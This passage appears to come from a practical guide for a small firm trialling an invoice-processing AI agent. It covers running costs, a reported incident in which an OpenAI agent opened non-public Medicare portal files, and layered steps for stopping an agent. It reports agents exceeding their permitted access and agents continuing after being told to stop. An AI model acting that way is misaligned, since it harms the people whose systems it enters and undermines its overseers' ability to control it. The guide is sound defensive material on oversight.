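The firm can calculate its own savings. Suppose its clerks spent an average of six minutes matching each invoice before it started using the agent. Together with the approver's 3.3 hours, that came to about 43 hours a month, or $1,950 at $45 an hour. With the agent, the firm pays up to $200 in running costs, $315 for seven hours of reviews and approvals, and perhaps $90 for two hours of corrections. The cost per invoice falls from $4.88 to $1.51, and the firm saves $1,345 a month. If the trial took 60 hours of staff time, the savings would cover that cost in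 about two months.

The firm benefits only if the clerks have other useful work to do in the hours they save. The saving doesn't begin at once, because a clerk who checks every draft in full during the drafting stage may spend almost as long as she did before.

Temporary prices can also distort the result. The free period for dots on Enterprise ends on 13 January 2027, and Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) found no published rates for later use. OpenAI plans to charge flat rates that vary by type of work, and it already charges separately when a dot passes work to ChatGPT Work or Codex. A firm that tests a dot in December should ask for a quote before it calculates the cost per case.

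### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models normally have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

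| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

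OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office didn't learn of the incident until nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

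OpenAI took up to eight weeks to identify the incident and about four more to report it. In twelve weeks, the invoice agent would handle about 1,100 invoices. The firm can't assume that its vendor, or a supplier whose website the agent has misused, will notice a problem sooner.

A simple daily check would shorten the delay considerably. A script outside the agent's control can compare the accounting system's log with the list of permitted operations and alert the owner and deputy to any operation not on the list. It would miss a wrong amount in a permitted draft, which the approver is responsible for catching. The firm should also give the vendor a security contact address that somebody reads every day.

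OpenAI has previewed a system for sensitive customer data that would give customers more of this responsibility. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, an automated safety review would send full alerts to the customer, while OpenAI would see only each alert's category and severity unless the customer shared more. A customer with nobody to investigate the alerts might learn little from them.

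### Stopping the agent completely

If the owner finds the agent drafting entries for a supplier nobody recognises, pausing it is the right first step. But the pause button is part of the agent product, so it may not affect any work or access the agent has outside that product.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New runs | A run already in progress, or work the agent has passed to another agent |
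| Cancel its standing tasks | Scheduled and event-triggered runs | Copies of the tasks that colleagues have made |
| Revoke its tokens in each application | Access through its connectors | In some applications, a short-lived access token that hasn't expired |
| End its browser sessions | Access to websites it has signed in to | Software that uses a separate key |
| Suspend its account and remove its roles | New requests in the agent's name | Anything it can do through another person's account |
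| Check what is already in motion | Batches and messages that staff can still cancel | Payments that the bank has already made |

In an emergency, the administrator should pause the agent, then immediately suspend its account and remove its roles. If the accounting system checks roles on every request, it will reject the agent's next request even if the pause failed. The administrator should also save the logs before deleting any tasks or files.

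All the steps are necessary because changing a vendor's settings may not immediately end existing tasks or connections. When an administrator turns off permission for event-triggered tasks in ChatGPT, affected tasks can't process new events, but OpenAI says they may pause only when they next run. Tasks may therefore still be listed as active. Restricting which ChatGPT workspaces can connect to a company's accounts blocks new connections but doesn't automatically disconnect existing ones.

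Signing a user out isn't enough to stop an agent either. A user can end all her ChatGPT sessions from her security page, but she can't manage connected apps, sessions in third-party applications or sessions in Codex's command-line tool there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*. Claude Enterprise administrators can sign a member out everywhere, but Digital Matters notes that API keys, which let other software use Claude, and cloud sessions keep working. An agent may be running in one of those cloud sessions.

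Telling the agent to stop is the weakest way to stop it, because it depends on the model obeying. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* lists agents that continue after being told to stop as a risk of autonomous work. This happened to Summer Yue when an agent was working in her inbox.

The last step is to correct what the agent has already done, since none of the earlier steps reverses it. This requires people who know the work. For the invoice agent, the clerks should check that day's drafts, remove any that are wrong, and hold the next payment batch until they have compared it with the orders. If staff have already released a payment to the unknown supplier, somebody should phone the bank immediately instead of waiting for the investigation.

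The administrator then has to confirm that the agent has stopped. He sends a harmless test invoice to the mailbox and checks the mail and accounting logs for agent activity. A day without activity doesn't prove much if the agent had no work scheduled, so he checks again after Thursday morning, when the scheduled task would normally run.

The firm should rehearse all of this before the reading stage and record how long it takes. If only one person can revoke the tokens and he is on a flight, the agent may keep its access until he lands. The deputy should know how to pause the agent, and a second administrator should be able to suspend its account.

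Before restarting the agent, the owner should know what caused the problem and have a test that reproduces it. The administrator issues new tokens, restores only the rights the job still needs and puts the agent back in the drafting stage. If nobody can find the cause, the clerks should process the invoices by hand.
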